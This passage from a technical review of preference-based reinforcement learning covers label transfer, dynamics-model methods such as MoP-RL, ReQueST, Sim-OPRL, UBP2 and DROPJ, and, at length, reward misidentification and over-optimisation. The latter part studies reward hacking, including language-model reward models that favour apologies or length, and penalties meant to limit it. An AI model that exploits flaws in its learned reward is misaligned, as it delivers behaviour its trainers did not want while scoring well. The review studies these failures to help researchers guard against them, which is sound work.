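The algorithm first trains an encoder and a reward model on the related tasks, along with a network that represents the difference between two clips. When the agent starts on the new task, the algorithm matches each new pair of clips with earlier pairs that show a similar difference, using *optimal transport*, a method for matching two sets with the smallest total difference between matched items. It then labels the new pair by taking the weighted majority of the matched pairs' labels. For example, if three matched pairs have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the person preferred the first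 clip in the first two pairs and the second clip in the third, the algorithm labels the first clip of the new pair as preferred, with a confidence of 0.8. It lowers this confidence if the new pair looks unlike anything in the earlier data, and uses it to weight the pair in the Bradley-Terry loss. PEBBLE then trains the policy.

Wang and colleagues tested PrefO2O on seven robot-arm tasks and one walking task, with five runs each, usually transferring from two or three other tasks. They report that it matched or beat PEBBLE-style training that used perfect labels for the new task. An earlier method that adapts a reward model to a new task did poorly, even with 100 human labels for that task. When the earlier tasks used a different robot, PrefO2O's performance fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points. On a real arm, PrefO2O succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts at stacking a cube or moving an object,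 compared with 3 of 20 for PEARL, which matches raw states and actions.

This works because the tasks share some preferences. In all of them, people tend to favour clips in which the arm heads directly for the object. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that transfer remains unsolved when the new task depends on something none of the earlier tasks involved, such as keeping a cup level.

### Rewards from similarity to preferred behaviour

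SARA, the method in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, keeps an explicit reward but drops the Bradley-Terry loss. It puts all preferred clips in one set and all rejected clips in another, and discards the pairings. Tied clips go into both sets.

An encoder turns each clip into an embedding, and a second encoder combines a set of embeddings into one. During training, the algorithm repeatedly splits each set into random halves. It adjusts the encoders so that the two preferred halves get similar embeddings, while preferred and rejected halves get different ones. It then computes a fixed embedding $z^*$ for the whole preferred set. The reward at time $t$ is the cosine similarity between $z^*$ and the embedding $z_t$ of the trajectory so far:

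$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z^*).$$

An ordinary offline algorithm trains the policy on this reward.

A few wrong labels should have little effect on what a large set has in common. Rajaram and colleagues tested this by reversing 10, 20 or 40 per cent of a set of human labels. SARA's scores stayed stable up to 20 per cent, while individual competing methods lost as much as 73 per cent of their score on some datasets. All the methods got worse at 40 per cent. Across 24 combinations of task and error rate, SARA's advantage over every competitor was statistically significant. This is evidence that SARA tolerates wrong labels, but not that it needs fewer labels.

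Because SARA ignores the pairings, a mediocre clip that beat a terrible one counts as preferred, and a good clip that lost to an excellent one counts as rejected. SARA would therefore overrate clips that were mostly compared with worse ones, as Sun and colleagues' classifier would. Like the Bradley-Terry model, which Rajaram and colleagues criticise for assuming transitive preferences, SARA can't represent a cycle, because it adds up similarities to give each clip a single score.

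## Using a learned model of the environment

Preference-based methods use a dynamics model in two ways. One is to predict the results of a series of actions and show them to a person as a clip to judge. No robot has to carry out the actions, so the clip can show a crash without causing one. The agent can also use the model to plan. It tries many series of actions inside the model, scores the predicted results with the learned reward, and acts on the best, which replaces some of the trial and error in the real environment. Both uses are less reliable when the predictions are inaccurate.

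### MoP-RL, step by step

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, combine the two uses in a method called MoP-RL.

1. **Explore.** In a simple maze, the agent acts at random. In harder tasks, it trains on a reward for novelty. One network learns to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights, and its error, which is large in unfamiliar states, serves as the reward.
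2. **Fit the dynamics.** A network learns to predict the change in state from the current state and action. If the agent sees only images, a video-prediction model does this job.
3. **Pre-train the reward.** This step is optional and needs a few demonstrations, which can be poor ones. The software trains a policy to imitate them and runs it inside the dynamics model with different amounts of noise, for example with a random action 20 or 60 per cent of the time. It assumes that the less noisy run is better, and that the demonstrations are better than any copy. These automatic labels train the reward model without any human answers or real movement.
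4. **Plan.** The agent chooses each action by the cross-entropy method, explained below.
5. **Ask.** The software saves some of the clips that the planner imagined, and a teacher compares pairs of them. The reward model trains on the answers with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The cross-entropy method searches in rounds. Suppose an agent is choosing how hard to push to the right, and the learned reward rises with the distance it covers. The first round tries pushes of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The two best, known as the elites, are 0.5 and 1. The next round draws its pushes from a normal distribution with the elites' mean, 0.75, and standard deviation, 0.25. In MoP-RL, each candidate is a sequence of actions, and the planner adds a novelty bonus to the predicted reward. After the last round, the agent carries out the first action of the average elite sequence and plans again from the state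 it actually reaches.

The pushes in the first round have a standard deviation of 0.71, almost three times that of the second round. By the last round, the clips look so alike that a person would struggle to compare them. Clips from early rounds include pushes in the wrong direction, so MoP-RL keeps some of the rejected candidates from those rounds along with elites from the last one. An ensemble of reward networks then selects the pairs with the highest information gain. Keeping the early clips takes no extra computation because the planner has already generated them with the learned model. The late clips are useful too, since they show what the reward model currently scores highly, so the person can correct it.

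Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, which has no dynamics model. They counted complete runs in the environment, not steps. For the itch-scratching task, in which a robot arm must gently touch a person's arm in the right place, they reported average reward instead of success.

| Task | Method | Exploration runs | Further runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 60 comparisons | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% |
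| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% |
| | MoP-RL, 2 demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 100% |
| Maze from images, 1,000 comparisons | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% |
| | MoP-RL, 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 69% |
| Itch scratching, 80 comparisons | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | −46.1 |
| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | −26.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that MoP-RL needs far fewer interactions with the environment. This is true of the runs after exploration, but in total MoP-RL used about three times as many runs as PEBBLE in the simple maze and ten times as many for itch scratching. It used fewer only in the image maze. The researchers had to adapt PEBBLE to images themselves for that test, so PEBBLE's score of zero may partly reflect the adaptation.

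The paper's better argument for MoP-RL is that one dynamics model can serve many users. In the simple maze, each new user requires 200 further runs with PEBBLE and 30 with MoP-RL. If both methods reuse their exploration, each will have used 1,150 runs in total by the fifth user. The demonstrations also helped considerably. After 18 further runs, MoP-RL always solved the simple maze when given two demonstrations and never solved it without any.

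MoP-RL also taught the Hopper robot a backflip, after 5,000 exploration runs. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can teach behaviour that is hard to describe with a formula. But their teacher was a program that applied a hand-written backflip reward from Christiano's group, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover an existing formula. In all four tasks, the program made no mistakes and skipped pairs that were nearly equal.

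### Labelling dangers that nobody has met

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) had already used imagined clips to learn about dangerous states without visiting them. In their method, ReQueST, the user labels every transition in a clip as good, unsafe or neutral instead of comparing clips, and an ensemble of classifiers learns to predict the labels. Each category has a fixed reward, so the labels also determine the overall level of the reward, which comparisons do not determine. As Liu and colleagues point out, labeling is more work for the user, because a comparison needs only one answer for two whole clips.

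ReQueST constructs its clips from scratch. It adjusts the states and actions in a clip $\tau$ to maximise

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the clip's probability under the learned model and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the clip must be. The method uses four versions of $J$ in turn. They favour clips on which the classifiers disagree, clips with a high predicted reward, clips with a low predicted reward, and clips unlike any the user has labelled. A high predicted reward may expose reward hacking before the agent is ever deployed, since the user will notice if the supposedly excellent behaviour is bad. A low predicted reward produces examples of danger, which ordinary data may lack.

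In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It trained in the corner near the goal and was tested from the opposite corner, near the trap. Reward models trained only on labels of real behaviour from the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents ended up in it 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that real behaviour in training would not reveal the trap, and they used simulated users and only three runs. In a 2022 follow-up, Rahtz and colleagues applied the method to 3D environments, with people labelling the imagined behaviour.

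The agent may still enter unsafe states during training, while it collects data for the dynamics model. Reddy and colleagues reply that the model can be reused for many later tasks, and that the data could instead come from safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

### Imagined questions for recorded data

When the agent can only learn from recordings, people using OPRL compare clips from those recordings. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) proposes having them compare clips simulated with a learned model of the environment instead. The method, Sim-OPRL, trains an ensemble of dynamics models on the recordings and an ensemble of reward models on the comparisons collected so far. For each reward model, it trains a policy inside the learned dynamics, with a penalty wherever the dynamics models' predictions differ. It then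 runs these policies in the learned dynamics and selects the two clips for which the reward models' predicted preferences differ most, which people then compare.

The method is optimistic about the reward, in that it considers any policy that is best under some plausible reward and collects evidence that could rule it out, but it is pessimistic about the dynamics, because a question about a situation the model can't predict would waste a label. The final policy is pessimistic about both the reward and the dynamics. At each step, it receives the predicted reward minus two penalties, one for disagreement among the reward models and one for disagreement among the dynamics models. A constant multiplying each penalty sets the degree of caution.

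Pace and colleagues bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the complexity of the networks, the bound is

$$\frac{H R_{\max} C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}} + \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{N_p}}.$$

Here $H$ is the length of an episode, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions and $N_p$ is the number of comparisons. $C_T$ is smaller when the recordings cover the best policy well, and $\kappa$ again reflects how one-sided the comparisons can be. For OPRL, the second term has an extra factor, which can be very large, that measures how well the recordings cover whole trajectories of the best policy. Sim-OPRL removes this factor by simulating those trajectories. The proof assumes that training finds the best-fitting models and that the true dynamics and reward are among the candidates.

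Collecting more comparisons can't remove the shortfall caused by an inaccurate dynamics model. If $\varepsilon_T$ is the shortfall that would remain even with the true reward, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes a number of comparisons proportional to $1/(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2$. For a target of 20 points, increasing $\varepsilon_T$ from 0 to 10 quadruples the number, and increasing it from 10 to 15 quadruples it again. At 20, the formula gives no guarantee of reaching the target with any number of comparisons.

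The table gives the average number of comparisons, over six runs, needed to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. OPRL chose its comparisons by uncertainty. The last column is for a method that can collect comparisons of new behaviour in the real environment.

| Task | OPRL | Sim-OPRL | Real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
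| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The advantage over OPRL is modest in the three middle tasks and large in the other two. In the sepsis simulation, Sim-OPRL still needed three times as many comparisons as the method that had access to the environment and could keep improving its dynamics model. Pace and colleagues add that in medicine it may be easier to show experts invented patient histories than real ones. Doctors would have to find the invented histories believable, which these experiments don't test.

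### When the imagined behaviour cannot happen

Suppose a learned dynamics model slightly overestimates the grip of a car's tyres. In a clip generated by the model, the car takes a sharp bend at full throttle and stays on the road. A person prefers this to a clip in which the car brakes, reasonably, given what they saw. But a real car would leave the road, so the person has labelled behaviour that cannot occur.

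The harm depends on what the reward model takes as input. If the input is only the state, the reward model correctly learns from the label that being on the road and further along is good. The agent may still crash because it plans with the same faulty dynamics model, but better data about grip would fix that without new labels. If the input also includes the action, the reward model may learn that full throttle before a bend is good in itself, and correcting the dynamics model would not fix that mistake. In MoP-RL, the reward depended only on the state in the mazes, but on both state and action for itch scratching and the backflip.

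Errors also build up over a clip, since each prediction starts from the one before. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in a single step, and suppose that, under the same actions, the distance between two slightly different states grows by at most a factor $L$ per step. After $k$ steps, the predicted state can be wrong by as much as

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

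With an error of 1 cm per step, the limits are as follows.

| $L$ | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 8.8 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 57 cm | 11.6 m |

A robot that tends to return to a stable position resembles the first row, and one that is losing its balance resembles the last row. An engineer who measures $\varepsilon$ on recorded data will probably underestimate it, because long predictions drift into situations that the recordings don't cover. However, a comparison can still be useful when a clip differs from what those actions would really have caused. For example, the car can end up 20 cm too far to the left, as long as a real car could drive that way.

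Liu and colleagues don't describe any check on whether an imagined clip is possible. Replanning after every action stops errors from accumulating in the robot's real movements, but it doesn't correct errors in the clips. The novelty bonus may even make those errors worse, because it draws the planner towards states where the dynamics model has little training data.

In ReQueST, $\lambda$ controls how realistic the clips are. At zero, the states in a clip need not follow from one another, and at infinity each state must be the one the model predicts. Zero worked better in the navigation task, where it allowed queries about the distant trap, while infinity worked best in a car-racing game. But $\lambda$ only keeps a clip consistent with the model. If the model overestimates grip, it assigns the impossible bend a fairly high probability, so no value of $\lambda$ would remove it.

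Sim-OPRL's penalty can catch such a mistake if the dynamics models' predictions differ. If the models were all trained on data from the same dry roads, they may all make the same error on wet ones, and the penalty would miss it. Sim-OPRL's guarantee also weakens as episodes get longer. For a fixed number of recorded transitions, doubling the episode length doubles the first term of the bound, or quadruples it if the highest possible return also doubles.

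### UBP2: planning towards uncertainty

A method can avoid impossible clips altogether by asking only about behaviour that the robot has carried out. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, do this and use the dynamics model only for planning. UBP2 has ensembles for the reward, the dynamics and the long-term value. It gives an imagined plan the score

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu_r + \lambda_r\sigma_r + \lambda_d\sigma_d\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu_q + \lambda_q\sigma_q\big),$$

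where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_q$ are the average predictions of reward and value, and $\sigma_r$, $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_q$ are the uncertainties about the reward, the dynamics and the value at each point.

Suppose one plan has a predicted return of 10 and a total uncertainty of 1, and another has a predicted return of 9 and a total uncertainty of 3. With all weights set to one, UBP2 adds the uncertainty to the return, scores the plans 11 and 12, and tries the more uncertain one. Sim-OPRL's final policy would subtract the uncertainty, score them 9 and 6, and choose the safer plan. The difference makes sense because UBP2 can try the plan and learn from the result, while an agent with only recordings can't. When the comparisons run out, UBP2 stops planning and uses a policy it has trained in the meantime.

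Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with 10 or 15 runs each and between 500 and 10,000 synthetic comparisons per task. Its success rate was 76.1 per cent, averaged over a million training steps so that faster learning counts as well as final performance. Without the uncertainty bonuses and its own way of choosing questions, it averaged 62.6 per cent. Meta-Reward-Net and RUNE, which have no dynamics model, averaged 61.6 and 60.8 per cent.

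The dynamics model alone added about one percentage point, and the rest of the gain came from how UBP2 used uncertainty. Nabail and colleagues describe the reduced system as conceptually similar to MoP-RL. Their comparison better shows how much total experience is needed, because UBP2 starts without a trained dynamics model and learns one within the same million steps.

With five runs per task, removing the bonus for uncertain dynamics lowered the average to 69.8, while removing the bonus for uncertain rewards lowered it only to 75.5. Removing UBP2's rule for choosing questions lowered it to 69.3. That result is puzzling because the rule scores each pair of clips by adding the average predicted probability that the first clip wins to the networks' disagreement about it. Three networks that all predict 0.99 give a pair a score of 0.99, while predictions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give 0.66, so the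 rule favours questions whose answers the networks already agree on. Perhaps it helps by including the clips that look best, which are the ones the agent is about to imitate.

Planning further ahead had mixed effects. Nabail and colleagues chose a planning horizon of 7 or 11 steps for each task. The longer horizon raised the score on three tasks but lowered it on five others, in one case from 36.4 to 15.0. Growing prediction errors would explain this, although the results varied a lot between runs. Their theoretical bound on lost reward grows with the cube of the horizon and assumes well-calibrated Gaussian-process models instead of the neural networks they used. With camera images, UBP2 beat the methods without a dynamics model on a walking task but lost to them on a running task.

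They also tried turning the bonuses into penalties after training, as a cautious designer might. The success rate fell on all four tasks they tested, from 77.7 to 30.8 per cent for opening a drawer. They suspect that ensemble disagreement is useful for deciding what the agent should explore but is a poor measure of risk. If so, penalties like Sim-OPRL's may also rule out much harmless behaviour.

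### Driving inside the model and giving reasons

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) also use imagined clips, but a person creates them. Their method, DROPJ, uses a *world model*, which compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, predicts the next list, and turns it back into an image. They trained this model on 600 recorded drives in a car-racing game. A person then drove inside the model with the arrow keys for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, making some mistakes on purpose.

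The software cut these drives into clips of 20 steps and showed them in pairs. The person first said whether each clip was safe, meaning the car stayed off the grass and kerb. If only one was safe, it received a label of 1. If both were safe, the person chose the better one, which received 0.75. The Bradley-Terry loss for a label of 0.75 is lowest when the returns differ by $\ln 3$, or 1.10, whereas for a label of 1 it keeps falling as the gap widens. Safety can therefore outweigh speed in the learned reward. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem to this effect, but its proof only compares the sizes of the training updates when the predictions are near 50 per cent, so it does not guarantee that the agent will drive safely.

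A real person provided the labels, answering 500 questions in about 66 minutes. The car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain comparisons, but it also covered less distance. A car trained on a second person's labels scored 2,086 points and never touched the grass. An ordinary agent that practised on the real track with the true reward scored about 2,800, but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. The significance tests compare ten test drives of one trained car per method, so they give little indication of how much results would vary between labellers or training runs.

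The study also compared DROPJ with ReQueST, using a real person for both. ReQueST took over three minutes to construct each 50-step clip, or about four hours for 75 clips, while driving inside the model took five minutes. When the person applied ReQueST's three labels to clips from the drives, the resulting car scored somewhat higher than with ReQueST's own clips, though the evidence was weak ($p = 0.06$). Replacing the three labels with comparisons made a larger difference, leading to considerably better driving after 20 minutes of the person's time.

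DROPJ relies mostly on the person labelling the pairs to guard against prediction errors, by skipping a pair if the images are garbled. Out of 600 pairs, both labellers skipped 172, some because of such errors and others because the choice was unclear. Labellers can't catch an error that looks normal, such as a car having slightly too much grip. The method also needs recordings of some failures, because otherwise the world model could not show what leaving the road looks like. The claim that training involves no unsafe states therefore applies only after those recordings have been made.

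Wrong answers harmed the car's driving most when they concerned pairs that included an unsafe clip. The car still kept almost entirely off the grass when the researchers scrambled 60 per cent of the answers for pairs of safe clips, but its driving deteriorated sharply when more than 15 per cent of the answers were wrong for pairs with an unsafe clip.

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and its world model took 42 hours to train. In this version, the person also named the most serious problem in each pair, and each kind of problem had its own label weight. Giving grass a higher weight than the obstacles kept the car on the road but made it hit more obstacles. Lowering the weight for collisions with other cars also made the car hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them.

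## What goes wrong when a learned reward is optimised

A reward model learns to predict people's labels on a sample of behaviour. Policy training then searches for the behaviour that the model scores highest, which may be rare in that sample. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that accurate predictions on the labelled behaviour therefore don't guarantee good behaviour from the optimised policy.

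### A reward model that is right 95 per cent of the time

Suppose a set of recordings shows a robot moving in 40 different ways, each equally often. Thirty-nine are ordinary gaits with true rewards from 1 to 39. The fortieth is a headlong dive with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores every gait correctly but gives the dive a 40, perhaps because the robot moves fast during the dive.

The 40 behaviours form 780 pairs, and the dive appears in 39 of them. The model gets those 39 wrong and the other 741 right, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. A policy that maximises the learned reward always dives and earns 0, while one that picks behaviours at random earns 19.5 on average.

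Accuracy measures how many pairs the model gets wrong, but not which ones. Suppose the model had scored the dive correctly but reversed the order within each successive group of three gaits. It would again get 39 pairs wrong, but the policy would choose the third-best gait and lose only two points. Optimisation moves the policy towards overrated behaviour, however rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the output with the highest reward makes up only 2 per cent of what the original model produces.

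### Labels from the start of training only

In one 2017 test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The simulated judge supplied 700 labels for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. The resulting policies did poorly. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

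The researchers' explanation is that the policy's behaviour moved away from the early clips, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In *Pong*, an untrained player loses most points, so the early clips probably showed how points are lost but rarely how they are won. Labelling mistakes were not the cause, because the judge never erred. Unlike a policy trained with an offline method such as OPRL, the 2017 agent could move away from the labelled behaviour.

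### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies rewards that predict unseen comparisons well but produce bad policies when optimised, a problem it calls *reward misidentification*. In its three main tasks, a two-jointed arm must touch a target (Reacher), a robot must feed a person, and a robot must scratch a person's itch.

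They took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced some fraction of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. A program then compared every pair among 324 of the resulting runs, which gave 52,326 labels. The table shows averages over three training runs. The last two columns give the return that the learned reward assigns to each policy.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned return of policy trained on learned reward | Learned return of policy trained on true reward |
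|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The learned reward gives the failing policy a higher return than the successful one in every task. The failures therefore come from the reward, and a better reinforcement-learning algorithm would not have prevented them.

In the feeding task, almost all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give a higher reward for a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the distance. If the spoon is 30 cm in front of the face, both measures are 30, and both fall to 0 at the mouth. If the spoon is 20 cm behind the mouth, the distance is 20 but the signed difference is −20, so the model gives a higher reward than it does for a spoon at the mouth. As a result,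 the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Speed correlated slightly with reward in the recordings, so the model gave it a small positive weight. If that weight is 0.05, speed adds at most 0.1 to the reward at recorded speeds of up to 2, which hardly affects any comparison, but it adds 5 at a speed of 100.

Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward helped a great deal in Reacher, but not in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the model needs. In a separate comparison, hiding the food from the reward model reduced feeding success from 97 to 4 per cent, because the robot spilled the food and still brought the spoon to the mouth.

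More labels helped some tasks more than others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6 to 60 per cent for feeding, but only from 4 to 10 per cent for Reacher and from 0 to 1 per cent for itch scratching. HalfCheetah, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the inputs, was a partial exception. With the largest dataset, its learned reward was correctly higher for the policy trained on the true reward than for the policy trained on the learned reward.

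All the recordings came from one policy with added noise, so good and bad runs differed in many ways at once. The program also compared whole runs instead of short clips. More varied data might have separated the causes from the features that merely occurred alongside them. But the problem also appears in language models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that longer answers and heavier formatting raise scores.

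### Over-optimisation in language models

*Best-of-$n$ sampling*, the simplest way to optimise a learned reward, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Applying it to the 40 robot behaviours gives the following averages.

| Behaviours drawn | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 28.6 |
| 8 | 36.0 | 28.7 |
| 16 | 38.1 | 24.8 |
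| 32 | 39.2 | 17.0 |
| 64 | 39.8 | 7.7 |

At first a larger draw mostly yields better gaits, but as the draw grows further it mostly yields the dive. The true reward rises and then falls while the learned reward keeps rising, a pattern known as *over-optimisation*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They treated its score as the true, or "gold", score and used its preferences to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

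They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the responses it now gives. For best-of-$n$ sampling this is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 for 8 responses and 10 for 60,000. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

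where $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how soon over-optimisation cancels it. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and is back at zero when $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 responses and then tested it with 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction. Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

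Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to responses outside the proxy's training data, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For instance, longer answers may be better within the labelled range, but adding length does not improve an answer indefinitely. Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would still raise the gold score by half a point on average.

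Later work found the same pattern in other settings. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from checklists of criteria instead of a model of comparisons. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. Methods without a reward network have the problem too. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula above also fits direct preference optimization and related methods, and correcting for answer length did not solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the decline can begin before the first pass through the data is complete.

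The decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy whose error is the same everywhere does no harm under best-of-$n$ sampling. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true reward can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the gold scores of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ can raise the average gold score by no more than

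$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, so 500 times the data buys about 37 per cent more improvement. The formula also suggests letting $K$ grow with the logarithm of $M$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, that means roughly doubling $n$ when the number of comparisons doubles.

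Aouad and colleagues tested this range with labels from a 70-billion-parameter model. For their smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for the square root of $M$. The logarithm itself explained 99.0 per cent, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The limit holds however the proxy is trained, and it never falls as $K$ grows. To show that gains of this order are possible, the researchers use an ideal proxy equal to the expected gold score given the labels. Optimising this proxy cannot lower the gold score on average. The theory therefore explains why the gains run out better than why they reverse. The researchers leave tests with human labels and with full policy training to future work.

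### When a small error permits a large loss

Let $\varepsilon$ be the average size of the learned reward's error on the labelled data. For a policy $\pi$, let $C_\pi$ be the concentrability coefficient from offline learning, the largest ratio between the policy's frequencies and the data's. The average error on the policy's own behaviour is then at most $C_\pi\varepsilon$. The optimised policy $\hat\pi$ has at least as high a learned return as the best policy $\pi^*$, so its true return $J$ can fall short by at most the two policies' errors combined:

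$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le (C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\,\varepsilon.$$

Good coverage of the best policy keeps $C_{\pi^*}$ small, but $C_{\hat\pi}$ depends on which policy the optimisation produces. In the robot example, the model is wrong by 40 on one behaviour in 40, so $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the policy loses 39 points. If the dive were a hundred times rarer, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.01 and the loss would still be 39. A low average error guarantees a small loss only if it is small relative to the share of the rarest behaviour that the policy could choose.

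In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe the same gap in terms of correlation. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which average speed is the proxy for short commuting times. The two are correlated in ordinary driving, but no longer are when an algorithm maximises speed.

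They prove that a penalty for moving away from the base policy gives a lower bound on the true improvement. A simple bound of this kind comes from splitting the true reward into a part that follows the learned reward and a remainder that doesn't. With all rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy and $r$ as the correlation,

$$\text{true gain} \ge r \times \text{learned gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{\pi(x)^2}{\pi_{\text{base}}(x)} - 1,$$

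where $\pi(x)$ is how often the policy produces behaviour $x$.

In the robot example the correlation is 0.85, even though the highest-scoring behaviour is the worst. A policy that picks evenly from the 20 behaviours with the highest learned reward has a $\chi^2$ of 1. The bound guarantees that this policy gains at least 2.5 points over random choice, and it gains 9 even though it dives one time in 20. A policy that always dives has a $\chi^2$ of 39. The bound allows it to lose up to 21 points, and it loses 19.5.

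### Staying close to a reference policy

Language-model training usually penalises the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the $\chi^2$ divergence instead, computed from how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. In the robot example, switching from the top 20 behaviours to the dive alone multiplies the KL divergence by about 5 and $\chi^2$ by 39, so $\chi^2$ is a much stronger deterrent to concentrating on something rare. Including states in the comparison matters because a small change in steering can take a car somewhere entirely new. Penalties based on these visit frequencies improved true performance in all their environments, including traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar regulation and a language model.

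Other evidence is less encouraging. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty only stopped the policy sooner and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. When Tien and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the KL divergence from the learned reward, performance got worse. The estimate came from a separate network, trained in advance and then fixed, which the agent apparently learned to exploit as well.

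Keeping the policy close to a reference policy limits the damage from reward errors on unfamiliar behaviour, but it does not correct those errors, and it restricts improvement. It also requires a reference policy that already behaves tolerably. A language model usually has one before preference training begins, but a robot that starts with random movements does not.

### Fresh comparisons

New labels on the policy's latest behaviour correct the errors that optimisation has uncovered. A person who sees the robot dive will prefer almost any gait to it, so training on that label will lower the dive's score. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with new labels for each, should add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$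 are the same in every round.

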